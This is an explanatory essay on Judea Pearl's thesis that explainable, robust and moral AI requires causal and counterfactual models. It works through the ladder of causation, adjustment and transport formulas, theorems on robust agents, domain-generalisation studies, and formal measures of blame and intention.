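# Judea Pearl's case that trustworthy AI requires causal and counterfactual reasoning

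## What is the ladder of causation, and what does it prove about learning from data?

Judea Pearl is a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. In the 1980s he developed Bayesian networks, diagrams with probabilities attached that a computer can use to work out how evidence about one variable should change its estimates of the others. He then turned to the mathematics of cause and effect, and his work on both won him the 2011 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He and the science writer Dana Mackenzie explained the causal work to general readers in *The Book of Why* (2018).

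In January 2018 Pearl applied the same mathematics to machine learning. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) argued that a system that only optimises some property of the data it observes cannot answer questions about actions, or about what would have happened had things gone differently. Neither more data nor a cleverer objective function (the quantity that training maximises or minimises) removes this limit. Some researchers objected that deep learning is more than curve-fitting because it guards against overfitting. Pearl replied that the objective "does not matter" as long as the system makes no reference to the world outside the data. He calls such learning model-blind because the learner has no representation of how the data came about.

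The paper mixes a theorem about what data can determine with a thesis about what AI needs and a prediction about what machine learning will fail to do. Pearl wrote "I postulate" when he introduced the thesis that machines need causal reasoning tools to reach human-level performance. Ten months later, in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2018), he postulated the same for explainable and robust AI. In the January paper, he supported the prediction partly with an analogy. He recalled that Babylonian astronomers forecast the sky better than the Greeks did, but it was the Greeks, with their wild physical models, who thought of measuring the earth. The thesis and the prediction both depend on the theorem, which doesn't rely on analogy.

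### Three kinds of question

The ladder of causation sorts questions into three rungs by the information needed to answer them. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) set out the same ranking ten years before *The Book of Why*.

The bottom rung is association, or seeing, which concerns what you can learn about one thing by observing another. Pearl writes it as P(y|x), the probability that Y is y among the cases where X is x. For example, a shop can find out whether customers who buy toothpaste also buy floss by counting its receipts.

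The second rung is intervention, or doing. P(y|do(x)) is the probability that Y is y if someone sets X to x, overriding whatever normally determines X. One intervention question is what would happen to floss sales if the shop doubled the price of toothpaste. Pearl and Mackenzie point out that receipts from earlier weeks of high prices are a poor guide, because the price may have been high for a reason that also affected sales. In a shortage, for example, every other shop would have raised its price too, so customers could not have bought toothpaste for less elsewhere.

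The top rung is counterfactuals, or imagining. P(y_x | x′, y′) is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, in a case where X was actually x′ and Y was actually y′. For example, we might ask what Joe would earn if he had finished college, given his present salary and that he left after two years. Civil courts ask the same sort of question when they consider whether the injury would probably not have happened but for the defendant's action.

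### The model behind the rungs

Pearl defines all three rungs from one mathematical object, the structural causal model. It has observed variables, unobserved background factors with a probability distribution over them, and one equation for each observed variable:

v_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i)

Here pa_i stands for the variable's direct causes among the observed variables, and u_i for the background factors that affect it. The equation describes how the right-hand side produces the left, so rearranging it, as one would in algebra, changes its meaning. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives a causal diagram. A common cause of two variables, called a confounder, can make them vary together even when neither affects the other.

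We can get associations from such a model by drawing the background factors at random, solving the equations, and counting how often each combination of values comes up. We get the effect of an intervention by replacing the equation for X with X = x, leaving every other equation alone, and solving again. The do-operator means only this replacement. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), doubted that the operator makes sense as a general construct, though he agreed strongly that qualitative causal models and quantitative fitting serve different purposes.

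The difference between seeing and doing can reverse the apparent effect of a treatment. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an invented drug. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to the disease, which nobody measures. The drug helps these patients and harms everyone else. Only resistant patients develop hypertension, and physicians mostly give the drug to patients with hypertension. In the records, 74 per cent of treated patients survive, compared with 32 per cent of untreated patients. Yet if everyone took the drug, only 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if no one took it.

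With the right extra measurement the records are enough after all. The adjustment formula is

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|x,z) P(z)

The adjustment formula splits the population by Z, finds the outcome rate among people with X = x in each group, and averages those rates, weighting each group by its share of the whole population rather than its share of the treated. In the example, Z is hypertension, which 23.75 per cent of the population has. All treated patients with hypertension survive, compared with 1.6 per cent of treated patients without it. The weighted average is 25 per cent, the same survival rate that forced treatment would produce.

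This step depends on an assumption about causes. In Pearl's three-variable example, Z is the only variable that affects both X and Y, X does not affect Z, and Y affects neither. More generally, Z must block every route by which a common cause reaches both treatment and outcome, and it must not be an effect of the treatment. The drug example meets this condition because resistance influences prescribing only through hypertension. If physicians could also detect resistance in some other way, the formula would give a wrong number with no sign of the error. Pearl acknowledges that the assumptions in his three-variable example have no testable implications, so the data can neither refute nor support them.

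This is why Bareinboim (2025) treats the question, the data and the model as separate inputs to causal inference, where the model contains the assumptions. A causal question is identifiable if the data and assumptions together determine its answer. Outside Pearl's school, *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) also defines the field partly by its need for assumptions beyond those of associational analysis.

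### The firing squad

Counterfactuals require an extra step. Pearl and Mackenzie's standard example is a firing squad. A court either orders an execution or does not (U). The captain signals if the court gives the order (C = U). Soldiers A and B fire if the captain signals (A = C, B = C), and the prisoner dies if either fires (D = A or B).

Anyone who sees A fire can conclude that B fired too. But suppose A decides to fire on his own initiative. The equation A = C no longer holds, the prisoner dies, and A's shot is no longer evidence about B. Now suppose instead that the prisoner lies dead. Would he be alive if A had refused? Pearl computes the answer in three steps, which he calls abduction, action and prediction:

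1. Infer the background factors from what happened. The prisoner died, so someone fired, so the captain signalled, so the court had given the order.
2. Change the equation. Replace A = C with A = false, and keep the court order as inferred.
3. Predict. The captain still signals, B still fires, and the prisoner still dies.

The inference in step 1 distinguishes this counterfactual from an intervention. Someone who persuades A in advance not to fire, without knowing the court's decision, should put the probability of a death at the probability that the court orders the execution. Someone who sees the body and asks what would have happened if A had not fired already knows that the order went out, so the probability is one.

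When the evidence leaves the background factors uncertain, step 1 updates their probabilities instead. In the invented drug example, Bareinboim and colleagues find that only about 2 per cent of the untreated patients who died would have lived with treatment, while about 90 per cent of the untreated patients who survived would have died with it. So the physicians were choosing well whom to treat, even though the drug is harmful on average.

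A reporter could not tell from years of execution records whether soldier A's refusal to shoot would have saved the prisoner. In every record, either all five events happened or none did. A squad in which soldier B has only blanks (so that D = A) would leave exactly the same records, but in that squad the prisoner would have lived if A had refused.

### Two proofs with coins

A two-variable example proves that observational data alone cannot resolve this ambiguity. Let U be a hidden fair coin with values 0 and 1, and let X = U. In the copying model, Y = X, and in the common-cause model, Y = U. Both models produce (0, 0) half the time and (1, 1) half the time, so more observations cannot distinguish them. But if we intervene to set X to 1, P(Y=1|do(X=1)) is 1 in the copying model and 1/2 in the common-cause model, where Y still follows the coin. Any estimate computed from the data alone can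 match at most one of these values, so a learner with only the data must be wrong in at least one model, whatever its architecture or objective.

A single experiment on X settles that case, but experiments do not settle the next one. Let X and U be independent fair coin flips, with U hidden. X = 1 means that a patient takes a treatment, and Y = 1 means that the patient recovers. In the inert model, Y = U, so the treatment has no effect on anyone. In the switching model, Y = X xor U, which is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1. The treatment therefore reverses every patient's outcome.

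| Hidden coin U | Inert model: Y if untreated | Inert model: Y if treated | Switching model: Y if untreated | Switching model: Y if treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every column averages 1/2, so a trial of any size would show no average effect in either model. Experiments that set Y can't distinguish the models either, because X remains a fair coin flip in both. But the models differ about a patient who had the treatment and recovered. In the inert model U must be 1, so the patient would have recovered without the treatment, whereas in the switching model U must be 0, so the patient would not have.

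### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that these cases are typical. In their terms, a higher rung collapses into a lower one if every model that agrees with the true model on all lower-rung facts also agrees with it on all higher-rung facts. Under their Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which covers structural causal models with finitely many variables and no causal loops, the models in which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero. This means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of containing a collapse.

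The "almost always" in that result applies only to the gap between interventions and counterfactuals. Observational data alone never determine the effects of interventions, because for every model there is another with the same observational data and different effects. Experimental data do sometimes determine counterfactuals, as in the copying model. Y matches X in every experiment there, which rules out hidden differences between individuals.

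Having measure zero doesn't make such exceptions rare in practice. Strictly deterministic mechanisms have measure zero under a smooth distribution, yet engineers build billions of light switches and logic gates. Anyone who gives simple laws nonzero prior probability is also not using a smooth distribution. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, use topology to reach a similar conclusion, that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" (topologically negligible) set of models. That result also concerns the space of all models, not the ones people encounter. These qualifications don't apply to the gap between seeing and doing.

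The theorem only rules out answering higher-rung questions from lower-rung data alone. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result. The missing assumptions may come from any source, such as an expert, an old experiment, a law of physics or a programmer's guess. The restriction applies to people too, so an epidemiologist given the coin data could not answer those questions either. A learner that acts on its surroundings collects interventional data, which is why Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, on the middle rung.

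Pearl wrote in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference* that the restriction does not apply to prediction, diagnosis and recognition. He later said that it also does not apply to systems trained on text, in which people have already stated causal conclusions.

One of those seven tools, causal discovery, recovers part of a causal diagram from observational data, because different diagrams produce different patterns of independence in the data. If X and Y both cause Z, they are independent overall and become dependent among cases with the same Z. If X causes Z and Z causes Y, X and Y are dependent overall and become independent once Z is held fixed. An algorithm can use this difference to tell the two diagrams apart, but it cannot tell which way the chain runs. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two chains that generate identical data, one from X through Z to Y and one in reverse, where each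 variable after the first is a noisy copy of the one before it. If each copy is wrong one time in ten, then when X is set to 1, Y equals 1 with probability 0.82 in the forward chain and 0.5 in the backward one.

Pearl lists further clues to the direction of causation. In a linear model whose noise does not follow a bell curve, the effect is the sum of the cause and noise, so its distribution is closer to a bell curve than the cause's. Sudden local changes in the environment can also act as natural experiments.

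All of these methods add something to the data, usually faithfulness, the assumption that independence in the data reflects a missing causal link and not influences that happen to cancel. The switching model violates this assumption because X changes every patient's outcome, yet X and Y are independent in the data. A discovery algorithm that assumes faithfulness would therefore delete the arrow and choose the inert model. That is probably the right choice in most natural systems, but nobody can check it against those data.

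### Does imagining need its own rung?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin accepts that seeing and doing are separate rungs of the ladder, but denies that doing and imagining are. In his 2019 Boston Review piece on *The Book of Why*, he describes someone holding a fragile Tiffany lamp over a stone floor while a fly buzzes around. The person holds on because letting go to swat the fly would break the lamp. Someone who accepts that causal claim and doesn't let go is committed to the counterfactual "Had I let go of the lamp it would have shattered." Maudlin concludes that anyone who can reach the middle rung can also handle the top one.

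The example works because a lamp dropped on stone reliably shatters, so, as in the copying model, experiments do determine the counterfactuals. The argument doesn't carry over to the treatment. A doctor might know the result of every possible trial, with half the patients recovering in each arm, and still not know whether this patient would have recovered untreated, because the inert and switching models both fit those results but give opposite answers. Maudlin may still be right that anyone who can ask "what if I do?" can also understand "what if I had?", but understanding the second question isn't enough to answer it.

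Pearl replied five days later on his blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice. In *On Tim Maudlin's Review of The Book of Why* (2019), he grants that interventions can be phrased as counterfactuals but says they need not be. Erasing arrows in the causal diagram is enough for population averages, and randomised trials can check the results. But some counterfactuals cannot be expressed with the do-operator, such as whether a drug caused Joe's death or whether an employer is guilty of sex discrimination in hiring.

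No experiment on X and Y alone can separate the inert model from the switching model, but one that also measured U could. Suppose someone develops a blood test for U and runs a trial on patients with U = 1. Under the inert model they would all recover, treated or not, while under the switching model only the untreated patients would. This answers an empiricist who might go further than Maudlin did and argue that perhaps there is no fact about which model is true.

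## Why would explainable and robust AI need a causal model?

A patient who recovered after treatment may ask whether the treatment was the reason. The answer is no under the inert model and yes under the switching model. In a 2018 table of typical questions, Pearl puts "Why?" on the counterfactual rung, along with the question of whether aspirin stopped a headache. If explaining an event means saying what would have happened otherwise, a system that represents only associations cannot explain events, even if it predicts them well.

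### How likely is it that X was the reason?

Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation*, express the answer as a number, the probability of necessity. When X and Y can each be 0 or 1, it is

PN = P(Y would have been 0 had X been 0, given X = 1 and Y = 1)

Say that 30 per cent of people exposed to a chemical develop a disease, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else, and that one exposed person has fallen ill. Two assumptions let us work out the chance that this person would otherwise have stayed healthy. One is that exposure is unconfounded, so the exposed people would also have had a 10 per cent rate without the chemical. The other is that the chemical never prevents the disease in anyone. Out of every 30 exposed people who fall ill, 10 would then have fallen ill anyway, and the chemical accounts for the other 20:

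PN = (P(y|x) − P(y|x′)) / P(y|x) = (0.3 − 0.1) / 0.3 ≈ 0.67

The right-hand side contains only associations. Epidemiologists have long used the same ratio, but Tian and Pearl point out that it measures attribution only if both assumptions hold, and that researchers rarely state them.

Confounding can change the answer a great deal. Suppose that half the population is exposed, and that a trial shows 15 per cent of the whole population would fall ill if nobody were exposed. In the unexposed half, 10 per cent fall ill, so 20 per cent of the exposed half would have fallen ill without the chemical. The chemical then accounts for only 10 of every 30 exposed cases, and PN falls to 0.33. A court that asks whether the chemical more likely than not caused the illness should now answer no.

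If the chemical can also prevent the disease, we can infer only that PN lies between 0.67 and 1 from the original figures. It would be 1 if the chemical protected the 10 per cent who would otherwise have fallen ill and gave the disease to a different 30 per cent. For the coin-flip treatment, where half of each group recovers, PN can range from 0 (the inert model) to 1 (the switching model).

*Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) has a more extreme example, in which exposure raises the disease rate from 10 to 40 per cent in one group and lowers it from 80 to 10 per cent in another. If the groups are equally large and equally exposed, 25 per cent of exposed people fall ill, compared with 45 per cent of unexposed people, and the simple formula gives −0.8, which cannot be a probability. But four-fifths of the exposed people who fall ill are in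 the first group, and exposure accounts for at least three-quarters of their cases, so PN is at least 0.6.

We may also want to know how a cause produced its effect. For example, a drug might give some patients headaches, so that they take aspirin, which also affects their disease. The drug's natural direct effect is the change in recovery if everyone took the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Its natural indirect effect is the change if nobody took the drug but everyone took as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) shows that data do not in general determine the natural direct effect, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. But ordinary records are enough if no hidden factor affects more than one of the variables.

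### Why did the network say that?

The explanations discussed so far are of events in the world, but people who ask for explainable AI often want to know why a network produced a particular output. Researchers can find this out by experimenting on the network.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it starts by adding the first two. She runs it on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then copies the activations that she thinks hold the sum 4 + 5 from the second run into the first. If she is right, the first run should now output 9 + 3 = 12. In research on causal abstraction, researchers similarly propose a small causal model of a network and check whether changes inside the network have the effects that the model predicts.

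Other methods analyze the input. In *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, Shukla (2025) asks whether a classifier that labels a photo "cow" relied on the animal's body or on the grass behind it. Shukla's method divides the photo into patches, finds those most strongly associated with grassland and those that contributed most to the label, and measures the overlap. A more direct test would be to replace the grass with sand and see whether the label changes.

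These methods support Pearl in that they are causal. A researcher who only found that an activation correlates with the output "cow" would not know whether the activation affects the output. But the network itself needed no causal model, because the researcher did the causal reasoning. She also needed far fewer assumptions than an epidemiologist would. Pearl argues that experiments cannot answer retrospective questions because we cannot re-run an experiment on people who have already had the drug. But we can re-run a network on the same input with one activation changed and everything else (including any random seed) the same, so experiments on a network do answer counterfactual questions.

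However, a correct explanation of an output can mislead us about the world. A network could be trained on the records of the invented drug to predict survival from treatment alone. A perfect explanation of its output would be that it predicts survival because the patient took the drug. Yet giving the drug to everyone would lower survival. Communications of the ACM's *Causal Inference Makes Sense of AI* says causal AI can both show how a system arrived at an outcome and answer questions like "what if this patient had never smoked?" Only the second requires a causal model of the patient. Pearl's thesis is therefore right about machines that explain the world to us, but it doesn't extend to explaining how a machine reached its output.

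### When conditions change

Pearl argues that robust AI needs a causal model because a change in associations does not show which mechanism changed. If a treatment's success rate drops from 70 to 50 per cent, the patients may be older on average, or the drug may have become weaker. A doctor should keep treating young patients as before if only the mix of ages has changed, but perhaps not if the drug is weaker.

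Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, study transportability, the question of when an experimental result from one population carries over to another. They complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", and they try to state those assumptions explicitly. Their method marks on the causal diagram each place where the two populations may differ. An algorithm can then decide, before anyone looks at data, whether the result carries over and what else researchers must measure.

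For example, suppose that a trial in Los Angeles finds that a treatment works for 80 per cent of young patients and 40 per cent of old ones. Three-quarters of the population there is young, so the overall success rate is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70 per cent. In New York only a quarter is young. If age is the only relevant difference between the cities, we can reweight the results:

P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

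Here Z is age and the asterisk stands for New York. The answer is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50 per cent.

*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) shows how the same step can fail when Z is language skill, which doesn't affect the treatment or the outcome but is a proxy for age, which nobody measured. Suppose that in Los Angeles all young people pass a language test and all old people fail it. The trial's success rates are then 80 per cent for people who pass and 40 per cent for people who fail, the same as for young and old. In New York a quarter of people pass. If that is because New Yorkers are older, the success rate there is still 50 per cent. But if the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers just learn the language later, the success rate is 70 per cent, and reweighting by test score would wrongly give 50.

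The correction is different again if the treatment affects Z. Suppose Z is a blood marker that the treatment raises in three-quarters of trial patients, and the treatment works for 80 per cent of those patients and 40 per cent of the rest. To predict the success rate in New York, we need to weight these two rates by the share of treated New Yorkers who have a raised marker. We can't use the share among all New Yorkers, which is a quarter, because most of them have never had the treatment. If half of treated New Yorkers have a raised marker, the success rate is 60 per cent, provided no hidden factor affects both the marker and either treatment or recovery.

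So the same trial results and the same drop in Z from three-quarters to one-quarter can lead to an answer of 50, 60 or 70 per cent. More trial patients in Los Angeles would not help to choose between these answers, but a correct diagram would.

### Must a robust agent have a causal model?

The transport example shows that causal knowledge is useful, but a learner might adapt to new conditions some other way. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind note that the theory of transportability considers only assumptions about causal structure, whereas deep learning can exploit many other regularities. Inferring from the theory that every robust agent needs a causal model would be "proof by assumption", so they set out to prove the claim without that assumption.

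Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a decision and receives a payoff that depends on its environment. Someone then changes the environment by intervening on its variables and tells the agent what changed, but the agent can't retrain. Regret is the gap between the agent's expected payoff and the best achievable one. They prove that if regret is zero for every change in a large class, an observer can use the agent's choices to work out the causal diagram and the probabilities for all variables that affect the payoff. This holds for all but a measure-zero set of environments. If regret is small but nonzero, the observer gets an approximate model whose error grows in proportion to the regret. They also tested the procedure on 1,000 random simulated environments to measure how the error depends on regret.

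The copying model (Y = X) and the common-cause model (Y = U) show how an agent's choices can reveal a causal model. Suppose an agent earns a point for guessing Y correctly without seeing either variable. We tell it that we will set Y to 0 with probability q, and otherwise set X to 1. In the copying model, Y is then 1 with probability 1 − q, so the agent should guess 1 until q reaches one half. In the common-cause model, the probability is (1 − q)/2, so the agent should guess 0 whenever q is above zero. We can therefore learn the effect of X on Y by varying q and observing when the agent switches its guess. An agent with only observational data couldn't know which policy to follow.

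Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had some treatment. To make good decisions from the first day, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. They conclude that a medical AI with the same ability must have learned a similarly accurate causal model.

Here, "learned a causal model" means only that the agent's policy contains the same information as the model. The agent need not consult an internal diagram. The theorem also makes a strong assumption, that the agent can cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it can't observe. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer changes to have learned only part of the model. The theorem covers only the middle rung of the ladder, intervention. The inert and switching models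 give the same results for every intervention on X and Y, so an agent could adapt perfectly to all of those and still be unable to determine why a patient recovered.

The original proof covers only decisions that do not affect the environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend it to agents whose actions do, such as a robot that moves objects around a factory. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a parallel result for general agents, which can pursue many different goals in one environment. However, it also proves that an agent that optimises only its immediate payoff needs no model of how the environment responds to its actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result for general agents to those that choose partly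 at random, though an observer can recover only a less accurate model from them.

### Do causal predictors travel better?

A natural way to apply Pearl's argument is to train a predictor only on causes of the outcome, in the hope that causal relationships stay the same when other correlations change. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this approach on 16 tasks with tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covers several domains, so they could train a model on some domains and test it on another.

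The researchers sorted the features using published research and a medical practitioner's advice. For diabetes, they classed four of the 25 features as clearly causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" features also included some that diabetes may itself affect, such as obesity and diet. Six features, such as high blood pressure, were probably effects of diabetes. The researchers then trained about 42,000 models, using both standard methods and ones designed to find causal or stable relationships.

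In all 16 tasks, the models trained on every feature had the best accuracy in both the old and the new domains, within error bars. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy when moved to the new domain than the models trained only on causal features. Adding effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had such effects. The special causal methods, which Nastl and Hardt could run on eight tasks, never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

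The comparison was lopsided in some tasks. For deaths in hospital, the causal models had only five of the 7,491 features, and in seven of the 16 tasks they did little more than predict the most common outcome. But restricting a predictor to known causes nearly always discards information, so the disadvantage comes from the approach as well as the test.

Nastl and Hardt stress that their results do not contradict the theory. A predictor that uses all the direct causes of an outcome has the lowest worst-case error if the other variables can change arbitrarily. But many causes were missing from their data, and the changes between domains may have been mild.

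Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks where causal predictors did worst. Many of the supposedly causal features, such as race and place of birth in the income task, had the relationships with the outcome that changed most between domains, while those of many non-causal features barely changed. They infer that Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features or that there were hidden confounders. They also simulated an outcome with one cause and several non-causal predictors. The model with all features predicted better when the correlations stayed the same, and the causal model predicted better when the non-causal correlations reversed sign. The simulation confirms that the theory works when its assumptions hold, but it offers little reassurance to someone choosing features for a real task, since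 experts who had read the literature apparently failed to pick the stable ones.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes the result to hidden confounding. If an unmeasured common cause is more frequent in one place than another, even the association between a true cause and its effect will differ between the two places. A feature that isn't a cause can then improve predictions because it carries information about the missing variable, as language skill does about age. In slides for a 2026 conference, Reddy and colleagues report that XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, was 69.9 per cent accurate in new domains with causal features, 76.7 per cent with arguably causal ones and 77.0 per cent with all features. Invariant risk minimisation, a method that searches for relationships that hold in every training domain, reached only 64.9 per cent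 with all features.

Fokoué (2026) makes a stronger claim in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, which presents a theorem that any algorithm with guaranteed performance in new environments must encode causal structure. But the proof counts any feature as causal if its relationship with the outcome is the same in every environment, so a symptom that accompanied a disease equally often everywhere would count as one of its causes. The proof also assumes there are no hidden confounders, but Reddy and colleagues find that these are common in real tabular data.

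This is consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which is about agents that cope with nearly any intervention. Nastl and Hardt's predictors only had to work across differences such as those between one group of survey respondents and another. Ordinary statistical learning often seems good enough for that.

### Learned or built in

Pearl wanted to give machines tools, in particular causal diagrams and their logic. Richens and Everitt's theorem supports the claim that agents need causal knowledge, but it doesn't show that anyone has to build it in. The theorem applies however the agent was trained, so the agent could have learned its causal model by acting and seeing the results, or by training in many environments that differ in informative ways.

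Richens and Everitt cite an experiment in which a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in training. Othello is a small, closed system with fixed rules, but the experiment shows that a network can learn a usable model of what generates its data without being given one.

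Training cannot overcome the limits on what can be inferred from data. If a network is trained only on cases of a disease and its symptoms, and neither the data nor its built-in assumptions show which causes which, it cannot determine how to adjust when the disease becomes more common. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the learning problem.

A hand-drawn causal diagram may be wrong, but a critic can point to a doubtful arrow before anyone relies on it. To check a learned model in the same way, we first have to extract it from the agent. Richens and Everitt's procedure can do this only if the agent already adapts well, and to find out whether it does, we would have to test it under the changes we are worried about.

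## Would causal reasoning make machines moral or safe?

Pearl expected causal models to make machines moral as well as explainable and robust. In *Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and the Big Questions*, the last chapter of the 2018 edition of *The Book of Why*, he describes a household robot that vacuums while its owner is asleep. The owner says, "You shouldn't have woken me up." The robot shouldn't take this as an order never to vacuum upstairs again. If it knows that vacuum cleaners make noise and that noise wakes people, it can work out that vacuuming downstairs would have been just as bad, and that it may vacuum anywhere when the owner is out.

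The complaint compares what the robot did with what it could have done. Regret, many judgements of blame and the "but for" test in civil courts make the same kind of comparison. Someone who regrets doing x believes the outcome would have been better if they had done x′. Pearl and Mackenzie argue in *AI Can't Reason Why* (2018) that machines must reach the top rung of the ladder to assess responsibility, credit and blame. A self-driving car with this ability could assess after an accident what would have happened if it had not honked at a drunken pedestrian.

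### Intentions and free will

Pearl also wants machines to ask such questions before they act, using their own intentions as evidence. The invented drug example shows how this could help. A physician who knew only that the drug lowers average survival would never prescribe it. But of the patients whom physicians choose to treat, 74 per cent survive with the drug, and only about 60 per cent would have survived without it. A physician who feels inclined to prescribe it should therefore do so, provided their inclinations resemble those of the physicians in the records. Pearl's own example involves a bad inclination. A former smoker who wants a cigarette should think hard about why, and about whether resisting would turn out better.

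This would require a machine to have at least a causal model of the world, a rough causal model of its own software, and a memory of how its intentions have matched events. Pearl thinks such a machine would have a working equivalent of free will. He believes free will and determinism are compatible, and wants to know what the feeling of choice does for us. When a coach says "You should have passed the ball to Charlie," neither coach nor player could list every situation where the advice applies, but the player can still follow it by finding what prompted the decision and giving that less weight next time. Pearl conjectures that robots would play better football if they talked to each other this way. He does not mind if the free will is only simulated, since "faking it is having it", as he said in AI Podcast Clips' *Free Will is an Illusion*.

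A machine that can make choices could also make bad ones. In a 2018 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, Pearl defines evil as the belief that your greed or grievance overrides society's norms. He says a robot would be capable of evil if it had software for compassion and for obeying norms but consistently ignored it.

### Putting a number on blame

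The but-for test is too crude to settle who is to blame. Suppose Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, and Billy would have thrown his own rock if she hadn't. The bottle would have broken anyway, so the test doesn't count Suzy's throw as a cause. Joseph Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause handles this by holding fixed the fact that Billy did not throw. The bottle would then have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause.

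Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, build on that work to measure blame. They compare the action a that someone took with each alternative a′:

δ = max(0, P(harm|do(a)) − P(harm|do(a′)))

blame for a relative to a′ = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here δ is how much the choice raised the chance of harm, and c is the cost of an action to the person who takes it. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger N gives them less weight as an excuse. The degree of blame is the highest value obtained by comparing the choice with each alternative.

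In one of their examples, six people will die if an agent leaves a lever alone. If she pulls it, five will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. If she does nothing, she bears no blame for the five deaths, since she could not have prevented them. Her blame for the sixth death is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if pulling the lever has no cost to her. If pulling it would hurt her hand, at a cost of 2.5, and N is 10, her blame falls to 0.8 × 7.5/10 = 0.6. If she could also have saved the sixth person for certain by running onto the track, at a cost of 6, that alternative gives 1 × 4/10 = 0.4, and her degree of blame remains 0.6, the larger figure. By the same reasoning, we hardly blame Bob for failing to save Tom if Bob would have had to die to do it.

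Whoever applies the formula still has to make the moral judgements. They must choose N, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit is somewhat subjective, and the probabilities. A drunk driver may sincerely believe an accident is unlikely, and a doctor who never read the warnings may sincerely believe a drug is safe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge them by the probabilities they should have assigned.

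Blame is harder to assign in groups. If each soldier in the firing squad knows that the other will shoot, neither one's shot changes the prisoner's chance of dying, so each has zero blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner notice the same problem with fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. They suggest treating the group as one agent, which makes its blame close to 1, but they leave open how to divide that blame among its members.

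They define intention separately from blame. Louis wants an inheritance, so he plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 to him and jail is worth −200. If the chance of jail is 10 per cent, planting a bomb that is sure to work has an expected value of 100 − 20 = 80, and staying at home has a value of 0. The test of whether Louis intends an outcome is whether he would still plant the bomb if that outcome were going to happen anyway. If Rufus were going to die regardless, staying at home would be worth 100, compared with 80 for planting the bomb, so Louis would stay at home. If Sibella were going to die regardless, he would still plant it. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella, although he is fully to blame for both deaths.

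These definitions need different rungs of the ladder. To test for intention, we imagine that Louis stays home and Rufus dies exactly as the bomb would have killed him, which is a counterfactual. But δ only compares two interventions. If a doctor gives the coin-flip treatment to a patient who then fails to recover, δ is zero in both the inert and the switching models, because the recovery rate is one half with or without the treatment. We can therefore judge whether the doctor made a reasonable choice without using the top rung, though we need it to find out whether the treatment harmed this patient.

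### Judging and caring

The mathematical definitions take Louis's preferences as given, so he could calculate his own blame and intentions correctly and still plant the bomb to kill Rufus. A machine could do the same. The blame it calculates will affect its actions only if its objective gives blame some weight, and a causal model does not supply that weight.

Pearl treats the ability to reflect on one's own actions as necessary for a moral machine, and comes close to treating it as sufficient. In *Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, and the Big Questions* he calls this ability "the first requirement of a moral machine". He then writes that once we program self-awareness, "empathy and fairness follow", because they use the same computations with another agent added. He relies on this stronger claim when he rejects fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which lead to contradictions,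 and proposes to give machines our cognitive abilities and let them decide for themselves.

The stronger claim confuses two kinds of empathy: predicting what will hurt people and caring whether it does. A machine that models other people as it models itself may be very good at the first, as a con artist can be, without the second. The account of evil Pearl gave in Quanta Magazine is more plausible because it treats compassion as a separate piece of software that a robot could have and ignore.

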